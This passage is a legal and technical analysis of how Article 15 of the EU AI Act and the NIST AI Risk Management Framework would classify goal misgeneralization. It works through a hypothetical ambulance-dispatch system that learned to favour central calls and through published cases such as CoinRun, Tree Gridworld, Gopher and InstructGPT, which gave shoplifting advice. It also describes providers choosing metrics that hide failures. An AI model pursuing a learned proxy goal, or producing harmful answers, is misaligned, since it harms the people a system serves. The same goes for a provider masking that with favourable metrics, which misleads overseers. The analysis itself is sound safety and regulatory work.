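The words "in those respects" refer to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so a system that behaves the same way while its accuracy collapses doesn't satisfy the clause. This is a good answer if System B's provider argues that its system is perfectly consistent because it applied the same rule before and during the flood.

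The uncertainty about "lifecycle" matters less here. Some read it as the time a system is in operation and others as everything from design to decommissioning, but the flood happens within both periods. The wider reading would help earlier on, since Nolte and colleagues note that it may require providers to consider Article 15 during design, when someone could still ask what happens if the urgent calls start coming from somewhere else.

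Article 15(3) requires providers to declare accuracy levels and "the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. It leaves the choice of metric largely to them, and that choice could hide the problem entirely. If System B's provider declares the share of decisions that send a crew to the most urgent call, measured accuracy falls 35 points during the flood. If it declares the time between dispatch and arrival, measured accuracy may not fall at all, because crews still reach the centre quickly. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust under one accuracy metric than another, and compare this to "fairness hacking", the selection of favourable fairness measures. A provider could choose response time in good faith, because it is an ordinary thing for an ambulance service to measure.

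The metric also has to reflect which errors matter. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a video filter for children, where wrongly blocking a harmless video is better than showing a harmful one. For dispatch, a provider could measure how long the most urgent call waits. That metric would immediately distinguish System A from System B, but Article 15(3) does not oblige the provider to choose it.

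Annex IV, which sets out the technical documentation that providers must prepare, may be more useful. It calls for an overall accuracy figure and separate figures for the specific persons or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. If System B's provider treated suburban residents as such a group, the documentation would show 0 percent accuracy for cases in which they had the most urgent call. The provider would have this figure before the flood, and anyone who read it could see that something was badly wrong without a theory of goal misgeneralization.

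This depends on choosing the right groups, since a breakdown by age or sex might look normal. It also depends on having relevant cases. In the example, 5 percent of decisions before the flood were disambiguating cases, in which serving the most urgent call and serving the most urgent central call required different decisions. The CoinRun experiment had none, since the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. A provider in that position would have no data for that row of its table.

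### Errors, faults and inconsistencies

Article 15(4), which specifically covers robustness, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this.

System B's provider has a reasonable argument that none of the three words, "errors", "faults" or "inconsistencies", fits. The network computes exactly what it learned to compute, the maps are correct and the phone lines work. A flood is an event rather than an error. Even "resilient" seems slightly off, because it suggests recovery from a disruption, and the flood did not disrupt System B.

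A regulator has the better argument, though. Engineers ordinarily use "fault" to mean a defect that may stay hidden until the wrong conditions expose it, and a dispatch system that passes over urgent suburban calls has a defect even if nobody has noticed it. The regulator could also say that the flood creates an inconsistency between the pattern of calls in training and the pattern in use. Recital 75 supports this reading, since its examples include "unexpected situations". Recitals are not strictly binding, but Nolte and colleagues point out that the EU's Court of Justice has treated them as highly authoritative.

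If the paragraph applies, it sets a fairly strict requirement. Nolte and colleagues read "as resilient as possible" as stricter than the plain "resilient" that Article 15(5) uses for attacks. They suggest that the difference may reflect control, since providers can mostly control unintentional failures but have less control over attacks. That reasoning fits System B well, because its provider chose the training data.

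This strictness is limited because a provider deciding how much robustness is appropriate must take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. If engineers have no accepted method for finding a wrong goal in a certain kind of system, "as possible" requires less. The provider of a large model trained on many sources therefore has a better excuse for missing a wrong goal than the provider of a simple ranking system with a location field, who has little excuse.

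It is still unclear what an assessor would do under Article 15(4), but AESIA's guide gives some idea. The guide is non-binding and came from a Spanish pilot scheme for companies preparing for the Act. The agency says one aim of robustness is to preserve the accuracy a system reached in training, testing and validation. In one of its worked examples, a system that detects false crime reports must give steady answers when the wording varies slightly. The provider takes a set of reports, randomly changes 5 percent of the words in each and checks how the output changes.

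System B would do very well on a test like this. Changing a few words in a call does not change where the caller is, so the crew still goes to the centre. System A, which has trouble with unusual descriptions, might do worse. An assessor who relied on this test alone could conclude that System B was more robust.

The guide comes closer to the problem with "relevance", AESIA's term for how much each input affects the output. The agency recommends checking that a system's accuracy "is supported by the correct factors". For System B, this check should show that the caller's location has a very large effect. That wouldn't settle whether the system had learned the wrong goal, because a nearby crew arrives sooner and so location legitimately matters in dispatch. AESIA also notes that two models can rely on different factors and both be valid. But the check would give the assessor a reason to ask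 what the system had learned, which a 35-point drop does not.

### Backups, feedback loops and attacks

Providers may achieve robustness under Article 15(4) through "technical redundancy solutions", such as backup or fail-safe plans. Redundancy works best when the components fail independently. Suppose the provider adds a second dispatch system that is also wrong in 40 percent of cases during the flood. If the errors are independent, both systems are wrong together in only 16 percent of cases (0.4 × 0.4). They disagree in at least 48 percent of cases, because exactly one is wrong that often (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and disagreements that frequent would alert the operators.

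Suppose the second system is another network trained on the same call records, and it too has learned to serve the most urgent central call first. The two systems then always agree, and both are wrong in 40 percent of cases. The backup corrects none of these errors, and its agreement may even reassure the operators. AESIA also recommends automatic copies of data and models, which are useful after a crash, but a restored copy of System B would still have the wrong goal.

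A second network wouldn't necessarily learn the same goal. The call records contain few cases that separate urgency from location, so the goal a network learns depends heavily on its design and training method, and a different design might learn to prioritize urgency. The most direct evidence comes from CoinRun, where agents trained from different random starting points all learned to run to the right. That was one game and one type of network, but it suggests that training the same design twice may not produce a useful backup.

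A backup that did not learn from the call records would be more useful. The 2019 guidelines behind the Act mention switching from a statistical system to fixed rules or to a human decision. A simple rule that ranked calls by a medically assigned urgency code would disagree with System B in 5 percent of cases before the flood and 40 percent during it, assuming the codes were right. But the provider would have to run the rule alongside System B all the time. If the rule took over only when System B reported a fault, it would never take over, because no fault would occur.

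Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This could apply to System B if it learned from its own dispatch records. Suppose the service records a call as urgent only after a crew has attended and confirmed it. Sending crews to the centre would then produce more confirmed central emergencies, while suburban ones would go unrecorded. The next round of training would strengthen the wrong goal.

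The clause would address that loop but not the origin of the problem, since System B learned its goal before any crew followed its decisions. Continued learning might even help, because 40 percent of decisions during the flood are disambiguating cases. If someone reviewed every call and recorded its true urgency, the system would get plenty of evidence against its rule. Nolte and colleagues argue that Article 15(1) may still require providers to address feedback loops in systems that do not keep learning, because the loops can reduce accuracy over time.

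Article 15(5) covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, so it does not apply to the flood. It would apply if someone noticed the pattern and placed false calls from the centre to keep crews away from the suburbs. The paragraph's list of AI-specific vulnerabilities ends with "model flaws", a term Nolte and colleagues call vague. Because the rest of the list describes attacks and the paragraph is about cybersecurity, the term most naturally means flaws an attacker could exploit, even though a wrong goal is a model flaw in the ordinary sense. A provider who ignored System B's rule because nobody had exploited it would have a decent defence under Article 15(5), though not under Article 15(4).

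### Capability or achievement?

Article 3(18) defines performance as the "ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". The exact meaning of "ability" hardly matters for System A, because the flood made it worse at judging urgency and its results worsened as well. For System B, the answer depends on whether "ability" means having the skills needed to achieve that purpose or actually achieving it.

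Ordinary language supports reading "ability" as capability, since a surgeon who refuses to operate still has the ability to operate. Likewise, System B can rank suburban calls, as it does when no central calls are waiting, and it can get crews through a flooded city. Researchers who study goal misgeneralization also distinguish having an ability from using it, and Shah and colleagues made this distinction part of their definition. Barzdukas and colleagues showed that it can be measured in real systems, using a language model that refused questions it was able to answer. Annex IV arguably supports the same reading, since it treats accuracy as an indicator of a system's capabilities and performance limits. If legislators had meant results, they could have written "the degree to which an AI system achieves its intended purpose". On the capability reading, System B's performance did not fall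 in the flood, so it passes.

The case for reading it as achievement is stronger. The definition concerns the ability of the *system*, and the system on sale includes its learned goal. If engineers would have to retrain System B before it served suburban callers properly, only a future version has that ability. The definition also concerns the ability to achieve the *intended purpose*. Judging urgency and finding routes are parts of that purpose, but a system can do both and still fail to achieve the purpose as a whole.

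The comparison with a surgeon also fails, because a surgeon who declines to operate can still decide to do so. A product's ability in use depends mostly on what it does when people use it properly. Nobody would say a lift can take people to their floor if it always stops one floor below, even if its motor is excellent.

Technical usage also supports this reading. Tamponi and colleagues report that ISO/IEC 25059, an international quality standard for AI systems, defines performance as how well a system performs its intended tasks, which concerns results. The standard does not determine the meaning of EU law, but the committee drafting Part 5 will probably use similar language, and most providers will follow the committee.

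The Act's aims clearly support the achievement reading. Its requirements for high-risk systems are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a system that can send an ambulance but doesn't send one fails to protect a suburban caller whose heart has stopped. The capability reading would also have a perverse result, because the provider of the less skilful System A would be in breach and the provider of System B would not, even though System B could leave a caller waiting far longer.

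Even a court that preferred the capability reading might find that System B fails Article 15. Article 15(1) requires consistency in accuracy as well as robustness, and System B's accuracy fell by 35 points however "performance" is defined. Its provider would have to argue that accuracy also means ability, which is hard to reconcile with the duty in Article 15(3) to declare measured accuracy levels. The definition of "performance" matters more for the robustness requirement. If the coming standard defines robustness as maintaining "performance", a provider could test skills separately and try to use the results to show that performance had not fallen.

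The achievement reading still has two weaknesses. First, providers determine the intended purpose themselves, so System B's provider could describe it as dispatch under normal conditions and argue that the flood lies outside it. Recital 75's reference to unexpected situations counts against so narrow a view of robustness, and an ambulance service would be unwise to buy such a system, but the provider could still make the argument. Second, the reading leads to the same verdict for both systems, although they need different repairs. System A needs more examples of unusual and badly transmitted calls, while System B needs cases in which a suburban call is more urgent than a central one. Better call recognition and faster routing would help System A but would not stop System B from sending crews to the wrong place.

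### Risk management under Article 9

Article 9 requires providers to run a risk-management system, in which they continually identify, estimate and evaluate foreseeable risks as they learn more. This duty does not depend on how performance is defined. Providers must consider possible harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an ambulance that goes to the wrong part of the city is a risk to health whether the system lacks skill or pursues the wrong goal.

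This makes Article 9 a better fit for System B than any single clause of Article 15. A competent provider in a city with a river should think of floods, and it could discover the problem in an afternoon by simulating one with the urgent calls moved to the suburbs. The European Parliament and Council gave some support to a broad view of these duties in a recital to the 2026 amendments, which lists "unpredictable model behaviour" separately from "poor robustness or accuracy" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. The phrase fits System B only loosely, because anyone who knows its rule can easily predict its behaviour, but the separate listing suggests that the legislators did not think robustness and accuracy covered all the risks.

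Still, Article 9 only partly fills the gap. The flood was foreseeable, but the provider also needed to foresee that the system might have learned to follow location. Researchers have published many examples of goal misgeneralization, so a provider can hardly claim that the general possibility was unforeseeable. Predicting which proxy a particular system will learn is much harder, as Brown and Young found even with small agents in simple mazes. A flood simulation would catch System B because the flood moves the urgent calls, but it would miss a system that had learned to favour calls from landlines, unless the flood also cut the landlines.

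Article 9 also allows some risk to remain after the provider has taken measures, as long as that risk is acceptable. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a provider who doesn't know what System B has learned can get the probability badly wrong. System B's error rate equals the share of cases in which the most urgent call comes from the suburbs. That share was 5 percent in ordinary months and 40 percent in the flood, and it could approach 100 percent if a disaster struck only the suburbs. A provider who sees the 5 percent rate and assumes the errors are scattered would expect only a moderate increase in a crisis, and could therefore judge the remaining risk acceptable when it isn't.

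The data that providers must collect after release under Article 72 can correct such an estimate, but only after the system has made some of the errors. The standard for Article 9, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), could include guidance on how to anticipate them. It is further along than the standard for robustness, and went to CEN's members for comment in May 2026. A requirement in it to list what never or rarely varied in the training data, and to test what happens when it does vary, would have led System B's provider to test the location of the calls.

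## Where does the NIST framework place a system with the wrong goal?

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, has no category for a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. The closest text is under "valid and reliable", one of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Whether an organisation finds a wrong goal by following that text depends largely on choices NIST leaves open, such as how to word a requirement and which conditions to test.

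### A voluntary framework under revision

NIST released version 1.0 of the framework on 26 January 2023, under a law Congress passed in 2020. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and intended for organisations of any size in any sector. The first part describes the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The second part, the "Core", lists outcomes for organisations to achieve under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. An online companion, the Playbook, suggests actions for each outcome.

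Version 1.0 is still the current text, but NIST is revising it, according to its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The definitions of validity and robustness contain no such references, so they may well survive, although NIST could change more than the plan requires. NIST will update the Playbook after it finishes revising the framework.

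NIST also supplements the framework with "profiles", guides that apply it to one type of technology or use. It published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and announced another for critical infrastructure in April 2026. The concept note for the second, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), keeps the trustworthiness characteristics as the framework defines them.

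### The definitions applied to ambulance dispatch

System B, the ambulance-dispatch system that learned to serve the most urgent central call first, chooses correctly in 95 percent of cases in ordinary months and 60 percent during the flood. System A has the same scores, but its errors come from misjudging unfamiliar calls.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes its definition of validation from ISO 9000:2015, where the term means showing with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a "specific intended use or application". The result therefore depends on the requirements and on where the organisation gathers its evidence. An organisation with a pass mark of 90 percent could write a requirement about a skill or about an outcome, and could test either on ordinary calls or on cases where the most urgent call is suburban and central calls are also waiting.

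| Requirement | Tested on ordinary calls | Tested on urgent suburban calls with central calls waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Rank calls from the same area by urgency | System B passes | System B passes |
| Send the crew to the most urgent call | System B passes, with 95% | System B fails, with 0% |

Only one of the four combinations exposes the wrong goal. The requirement must specify an outcome, not just a skill that System B has, and the test must use the right cases instead of the usual mix of calls.

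NIST takes its definition of reliability from a different document, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, which defines it as an item's ability to "perform as required" for a set period without failing, "under given conditions". If the organisation defines those conditions as ordinary demand, System B's performance in the flood doesn't count towards its reliability. That choice is harder to defend because NIST says reliability concerns expected use over a period that can include the system's entire lifetime, and a dispatch service beside a river should probably expect a flood in that time. The organisation could also choose much narrower conditions, such as the most urgent call being in the suburbs while central calls are waiting. System B fails every time under those conditions, whether or not there is a flood.

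The same ISO/IEC document defines accuracy as the closeness of results to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". To apply this to dispatch, someone has to decide which result to compare. System B's judgements of urgency may be close to a doctor's, even though its choice of call is often wrong.

NIST recommends realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, and says accuracy measures should show that results hold beyond the training conditions. A representative set of 1,000 ordinary decisions would contain about 50 in which the most urgent call came from the suburbs. System B would get all 50 wrong and still score 95 percent. Splitting the results by area would reveal the pattern, but NIST says only that accuracy measurements "may include" such a breakdown.

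The Playbook's chapter on measurement, *Measure*, is more specific. It suggests separating results by race, age, gender, ethnicity, ability and region. Separating them by region would catch System B. An editor removing references to diversity might cut this list, which would unfortunately remove region too.

NIST treats "robustness" and "generalizability" as the same thing, and again uses the definition in ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022. A robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". This is weaker than the ISO/IEC 22989 definition, which has "any circumstances", because the organisation can choose the variety. If the organisation includes a flood and measures correct decisions, Systems A and B both fail by the same 35 points. System B's skills generalise to the flood and its goal doesn't, but a single level of performance doesn't separate the two.

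### Limiting harm in an unexpected setting

NIST then adds that a robust system must perform "exactly as it does under expected uses" and, in an unexpected setting, should also "perform in ways that minimize potential harms to people". System B arguably meets the first requirement, since it applies the same rule in the flood as on any other day, but it fails the second.

That demand comes closer to the wrong-goal case than any of the definitions, because harm depends on how a system fails as well as how often. Suppose ten central calls are waiting, no new ones arrive, and a free crew passes over a suburban caller who has the most urgent case. With System A, the caller again waits for about 1.7 crews on average if the errors are independent. System B sends the next nine crews to the remaining central calls and the tenth to the suburban caller. The two systems make the same number of wrong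 decisions in the flood, but here the caller waits about six times as long after an error by System B.

Langosco and colleagues gave goal misgeneralization its own name for much the same reason, the harm a competent system can do with the wrong goal. NIST also advises organisations to consider that some types of failure cause greater harm than others, and to consider human intervention where a system can't detect or correct its own errors. This applies to System B, because its calculations register no error when it passes over a suburban call, so nothing prompts it to ask for help.

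System B does badly whether or not the flood counts as an "unexpected setting". A provider might argue that it doesn't, because everyone knows that rivers flood, but then floods belong among the conditions in which the system has to be reliable. If the provider didn't expect floods, the demand to limit harm applies. It is hard to see a description of the flood that would avoid both requirements.

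The harm sentence still doesn't test for wrong goals. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin hurts nobody, so it could satisfy the sentence while pursuing a clearly wrong goal. An incompetent system could violate it by freezing at a dangerous moment. The sentence does cover wrong goals that hurt people when a system pursues them well, which are the ones a risk framework most needs to find.

System B gets mixed results on two other NIST characteristics, safety and resilience. A safe system should not endanger life "under defined conditions", which again leaves the organisation to define the conditions. One NIST description defines resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. System B is very resilient by that description, because its accuracy returns to 95 percent without repairs when the water recedes. NIST's longer description includes safe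 and graceful degradation where necessary, which is harder to reconcile with leaving one part of a city without ambulances.

An organisation might also file the problem under fairness, where NIST includes "computational and statistical" bias. NIST traces this bias to systematic errors that often come from unrepresentative samples, which describes the call records behind System B quite well. Fairness would be a sensible place to look for System B's wrong goal, but a fairness review would have had no reason to move the coin in CoinRun, because the coin's position doesn't involve any group of people.

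### What an organisation would record about the learned goal

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists outcomes under each function and says they are not a checklist, so organisations may select among them. Most users start with the map function, where the organisation documents the system's intended purpose, the settings in which people will use it, its requirements and the assumptions behind them. For System B, the entry would be something like "send each free crew to the most urgent call". This records only the intended goal, so any evidence about the learned goal has to come from the measure function.

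Measure 2.5 is the most relevant outcome. It calls for a demonstration that the system is valid and reliable, and for a record of the limits of its "generalizability beyond the conditions under which the technology was developed". An organisation could satisfy the request for a record by writing that it hasn't tested the system in floods, which would be true but wouldn't show how the system behaves in one. A more informative entry would say that accuracy falls by one percentage point for every percentage-point rise in the share of cases where the most urgent call is suburban. This comes close to describing the learned goal, even if the entry's author has never heard of goal misgeneralization. The organisation can write such an entry only if it has varied that share in its tests, or at least separated the results by area.

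In its Playbook, NIST gives useful advice on Measure 2.5, saying that organisations should look for ways to explore a system's limitations, including by testing it in conditions that differ from those in which it will operate. NIST also warns that poor validation can leave confounding variables and spurious correlations undetected. Location in the dispatch records is one such confounding variable, because it was correlated with urgency but was not what mattered.

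The same passage uses "proxies" in a different sense than research on goal misgeneralization does. NIST means indicators that developers choose to stand for something they can't measure directly, such as a score for "hireability". It advises developers to check construct validity, which is whether the indicator measures what they say it measures. That check would find a bad definition of urgency but not System B's problem, because the developers measured urgency correctly and the system picked up location on its own.

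Measure 2.6 calls for evidence that a system is safe and "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". This suits System A better than System B. In the flood, System A receives descriptions it can't interpret, so a fallback that hands unfamiliar calls to a human dispatcher would catch many of its errors. The same fallback might never operate for System B, which can interpret the suburban calls and so isn't beyond its knowledge limits in any ordinary sense. To make System B fail safely, the provider would need a trigger based on results, such as an alert whenever two crews in a row pass over the most urgent call.

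For this outcome, NIST suggests stress tests under likely scenarios and beyond known limitations, and tests that recreate past incidents and near misses. It also recommends recording the conditions in which the system has failed safely. An organisation that looked up how floods had affected other ambulance services would have a decent chance of moving the urgent calls in one of its tests, though it might only close roads and add callers.

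Some less prominent outcomes would also help. Under Measure 2.9, the organisation explains the model and interprets its output in context. The Playbook suggests estimating the importance of each input, but cautions that explanations may not summarise a complex system accurately. Measure 2.13 covers whether the organisation's tests are effective. A reviewer could ask whether a test would have given a different score to a system that followed location instead of urgency. A test with a simple pass mark of 90 percent on ordinary calls would not have done so.

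Under Measure 1.1, organisations also document the risks they will not or cannot measure, and the Playbook recommends that they justify each omission. This is probably the most honest place to mention a learned goal that nobody has been able to identify. It suits a case like CoinRun, where the training levels contain no evidence that could distinguish the possible goals. An entry might read: "In all our data the coin is at the end of the level. We do not know what the agent does when the coin is elsewhere."

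The outcomes leave so much to the organisation that two careful-looking files on System B could differ a great deal.

| Outcome | An entry that looks sufficient | An entry that would expose the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1, risks left unmeasured | Effect of extreme weather | Whether the system follows urgency or location |
| Measure 2.3, performance in conditions like those of use | 95% correct | 100% when the most urgent call is central, 0% when it is suburban |
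| Measure 2.5, limits of generalizability | Not tested in floods | Accuracy falls as more of the most urgent calls come from the suburbs |
| Measure 2.6, safe failure | Human dispatchers take over if the maps or phone lines fail | Human dispatchers take over when crews repeatedly pass over the most urgent call |
| Measure 2.9, explanation of the model | Location has a large effect on decisions | A waiting central call outweighs any difference in urgency |

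NIST does push organisations towards the fuller entries. Its advice on independent assessors recommends measuring "pockets of failures" with potentially serious consequences, as well as averages. System B's 5 percent of wrong decisions is one such pocket. Under Measure 4.2, domain experts also judge whether the system is "performing consistently as intended", and an ambulance crew might well notice that System B never sends them to the suburbs while anyone in the centre is waiting.

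The manage function covers what the organisation does with its findings. The organisation decides whether the system achieves its intended purposes. NIST also says it needs a way to switch off or override systems whose "performance or outcomes" are "inconsistent with intended use". Including outcomes is helpful because the operator of System B can turn the system off without first deciding whether an unused skill counts as performance.

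NIST's drafts from 2026 still rely on the organisation's own choices. Sheh and Stanley list monitoring for changes in the environment "outside verified regions of validity" among the features that could make infrastructure systems more trustworthy. This monitoring would work for System B only if someone had included the location of urgent calls in the verified region. If they had verified only call volume and line quality, a flood that left both within the usual range would raise no alarm.

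In August, NIST released a draft called *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), with comments open until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The American National Standards Institute, in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), describes the framework as a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives. An organisation could presumably make it an objective to find out which goal its system had learned, but if it didn't think to do so, its evaluation would test other things.

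NIST's November bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", a distinction that would be useful in the framework itself. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the term federal agencies now use for AI under an executive order.) System A malfunctions in the flood, whereas System B works normally and takes actions nobody intended. The bulletin only announces a workshop report on handling incidents, and the list doesn't define its terms, so this is weak evidence that NIST's thinking has changed.

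### Compared with EU law

The NIST framework is voluntary, whereas Article 15 of the EU AI Act will bind providers of high-risk systems from December 2027 at the earliest. Still, NIST's wording gives System B's provider less room for argument. The Act defines performance as an "ability" to achieve the intended purpose, so the provider can point to skills that the system has but doesn't use. NIST also uses "ability" to define reliability and robustness, but it means the ability to perform as required or to maintain performance, and validation depends on whether the system has fulfilled its requirements. The Act requires more once a defect is found. Under the NIST framework, an organisation that records System B's neglect of the suburbs has done the documentation that Measure 2.5 calls for. Leaving the system unchanged would be hard to reconcile with Measure 2.6, but it would break no rule.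 A provider under Article 15 must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness even if it has documented the defect. The European robustness standard doesn't exist yet, so the provider could reasonably use tests from the Playbook in the meantime, but passing them would create no presumption of compliance with the Act.

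## How would documented cases be classified under these rules?

Most published cases of goal misgeneralization would count as robustness failures under these rules, provided someone measured the result the designers wanted. A few would fit better in other categories, and at least one might go unnoticed. The exercise is hypothetical because nearly all the systems are research agents or experimental language models, and no law treats a game-playing agent as high-risk. But unlike the two ambulance-dispatch systems, these systems exist, and researchers recorded how they behaved when conditions changed.

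Suppose that a provider had to assess each one under Article 15 of the EU AI Act and the NIST framework. In simplified form, the two texts offer four categories:

- accuracy: the system falls short of its declared accuracy in the conditions for which the provider declared it
- robustness: results get worse when conditions change
- feedback loop: a system that is still learning distorts its own later inputs
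- validity: evidence shows that the system does not meet a stated requirement, whatever its usual score

### Six games and two language models

Besides CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues built three examples from the same collection of games. In one, they trained a mouse to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they then put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ran to the corner and ignored it. They also tried training with the cheese at a random spot within a region around that corner. Until the region was quite large, the mouse still relied on location, even though the corner no longer matched the cheese's position exactly.

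In the second example, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the only path to the gem went through the line).

In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good plan. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to gather them all before opening the last chest.

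The DeepMind group's *Goal Misgeneralization* adds two games in which the agent changes the conditions. In Monster Gridworld, an agent on a 14-by-14 grid gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best plan is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples afterwards. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps, which often give trained agents time to destroy all the monsters. This agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Its behaviour lay somewhere between pursuing the intended goal and pursuing only shields.

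In Tree Gridworld, the agent gains a point for each tree it chops down, and new trees grow faster when more are standing. With n trees on a grid that holds at most ten, the chance of a new tree at each step is

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11).

The chance of a tree growing back was about 29 percent with nine trees left, 9 percent with one, and one in a million with none. The agent learned continuously, with no separate test phase. At first it chopped so badly that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was good at chopping, it cleared the whole forest in most copies of the game, then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. In a variant where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the forest never recovered.

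In the game with the coloured spheres, an agent kept following an "anti-expert" that took the wrong route, and it scored far worse than a policy that moves at random. The agent received its own past reward as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the penalties. It came from other researchers' work on learning by imitation, which was not intended to produce this failure.

The two remaining examples involve language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a dialogue in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 and asks the user for any value it doesn't know. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher performed well on expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still tended to produce a question. Given 6 + 2, it first produced "What's 6?" and then gave the answer 8 after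 the user had supplied the value.

InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues call this only a possible example of goal misgeneralization. They suspect that training included few harmful questions, so the goal "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did.

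| Example | Intended goal | Learned goal | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Reach the cheese | Reach the upper right corner | Robustness |
| Maze with gem | Reach the line, presumably | Reach the yellow object | Not caught, unless the provider has specified shape |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys, opening some chests on the way | Robustness if the score counts time, otherwise often not caught |
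| Monster Gridworld | Collect apples and avoid monsters | Collect apples and shields | Robustness |
| Tree Gridworld | Chop trees sustainably | Chop trees as fast as possible | Feedback loop |
| Gopher | Compute the answer with as few questions as possible | Ask at least one question, then compute | Validity |
| Coloured spheres | Visit the spheres in the right order | Follow the partner | Robustness |
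| InstructGPT | Be helpful, truthful and harmless | Be informative, even when that is harmful | Validity |

No case in the table is an accuracy failure alone. This is almost true by definition, because a system that misgeneralizes its goal did well in its training conditions, and a provider will usually declare accuracy for similar conditions. Accuracy is used here to measure robustness. The assessor notices the mouse's problem because the share of mazes in which it finds the cheese falls.

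### The hard rows

The gem case is hard to classify because the test had no right answer. Training rewarded a yellow line, and neither test object was one. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines and not gems. A provider who had never thought about colour and shape would have set no requirement that the system could fail. Worse, because providers define the intended purpose, this one could decide afterwards that the product was for finding yellow things, and the 89 percent would then count as a fairly good result.

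The classification of Keys and Chests depends on what the score includes. An agent that collects ten useless keys and then opens every chest has only wasted time, so a score that ignores time will not fall. In some episodes, however, the agent left chests unopened because it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys displayed in its own inventory at the edge of the screen. An assessor would then see a lower average score without any obvious pattern. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who used the game in later experiments, found it difficult to define the proxy and settled on counting the keys the agent carried. Their test levels had at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably pursuing keys for their own sake. A general-purpose robustness test would be unlikely to include that count.

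In both Tree Gridworld and Monster Gridworld, the agent's own success changes the world around it, but the two cases fall into different categories. The feedback-loop clause in Article 15(4) covers systems that continue learning after release. The tree-chopping agent does, whereas the monster-fighting agent had finished learning before its test. The clause is still a slightly awkward fit for the tree-chopping agent, because it concerns biased outputs that influence later inputs. For a long time nothing was wrong with this agent's outputs, since chopping earned the correct reward, and the damage came from the agent getting better at chopping.

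Gopher would pass an accuracy test that looked only at final answers, because the needless question doesn't make the answer wrong. It fails a requirement to avoid needless questions, so validity is the closest category. Under the prompt's instructions, the computer provides the value once it knows all the variables, so a careful assessor could have derived the requirement from them.

It is unclear whether InstructGPT's feedback was correct. Raters were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. If they would have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal, the model was doing what its training rewarded, and the case would be specification gaming. One of InstructGPT's developers told Shah and colleagues that the ratings on such questions were probably quite inconsistent, and they left the matter open. The coarseness of the rules is an advantage here, because an assessor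 doesn't have to settle the matter either. If the provider promised a harmless model, giving instructions for shoplifting breaks that promise whatever the cause.

### What an assessor would have to measure

All of these classifications assume that the assessor measured the intended outcome in the changed conditions. In most of the examples, another reasonable-looking measure would have hidden the problem.

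| Example | A measure that would miss the wrong goal | A measure that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and Chests | Chests opened by the end, in many episodes | Time taken to open them, or surplus keys carried |
| Monster Gridworld | Attacks by monsters, which stop once they are all dead | Apples collected over 200 steps |
| Tree Gridworld | Trees chopped in the first productive period | Trees chopped over the long run, or trees left standing |
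| Gopher | Share of correct final answers | Number of questions whose answer was already known |
| Coloured spheres | How closely the agent follows its partner | Reward when the partner is wrong |
| InstructGPT | How informative the answers are | How harmful the answers to harmful questions are |

The measures in the middle column are reasonable. A developer working on imitation would check how well an agent imitates, and a developer of a calculator would check its sums. These measures also test the skills that the learned goal requires, so a system pursuing that goal will tend to do well on them.

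Even an assessor who chooses the right measure loses a lot of useful information by filing the result under robustness. The maze with the cheese, Monster Gridworld and the spheres would all get roughly the same entry, "performance falls when conditions change", which leaves out that the agent kept its skill and what it used the skill for. An assessor can use those details to predict other failures. For example, someone who knows that the mouse runs to the upper right corner can work out where the cheese has to be for the mouse to find it, which they could not do from the drop in success rate alone.

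Classifying these cases as robustness failures also tends to obscure the difference between doing nothing useful and doing harm. In the spheres example, an agent that got stuck and one that collected penalties would both show a drop from a high score. A provider could preserve the distinction with little extra work by reporting each result alongside that of a policy that acts at random, since a system that does much worse than chance is probably using its abilities to pursue some goal. Neither Article 15 nor the NIST framework specifically requires or recommends that comparison.

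### Language models in 2025 and 2026

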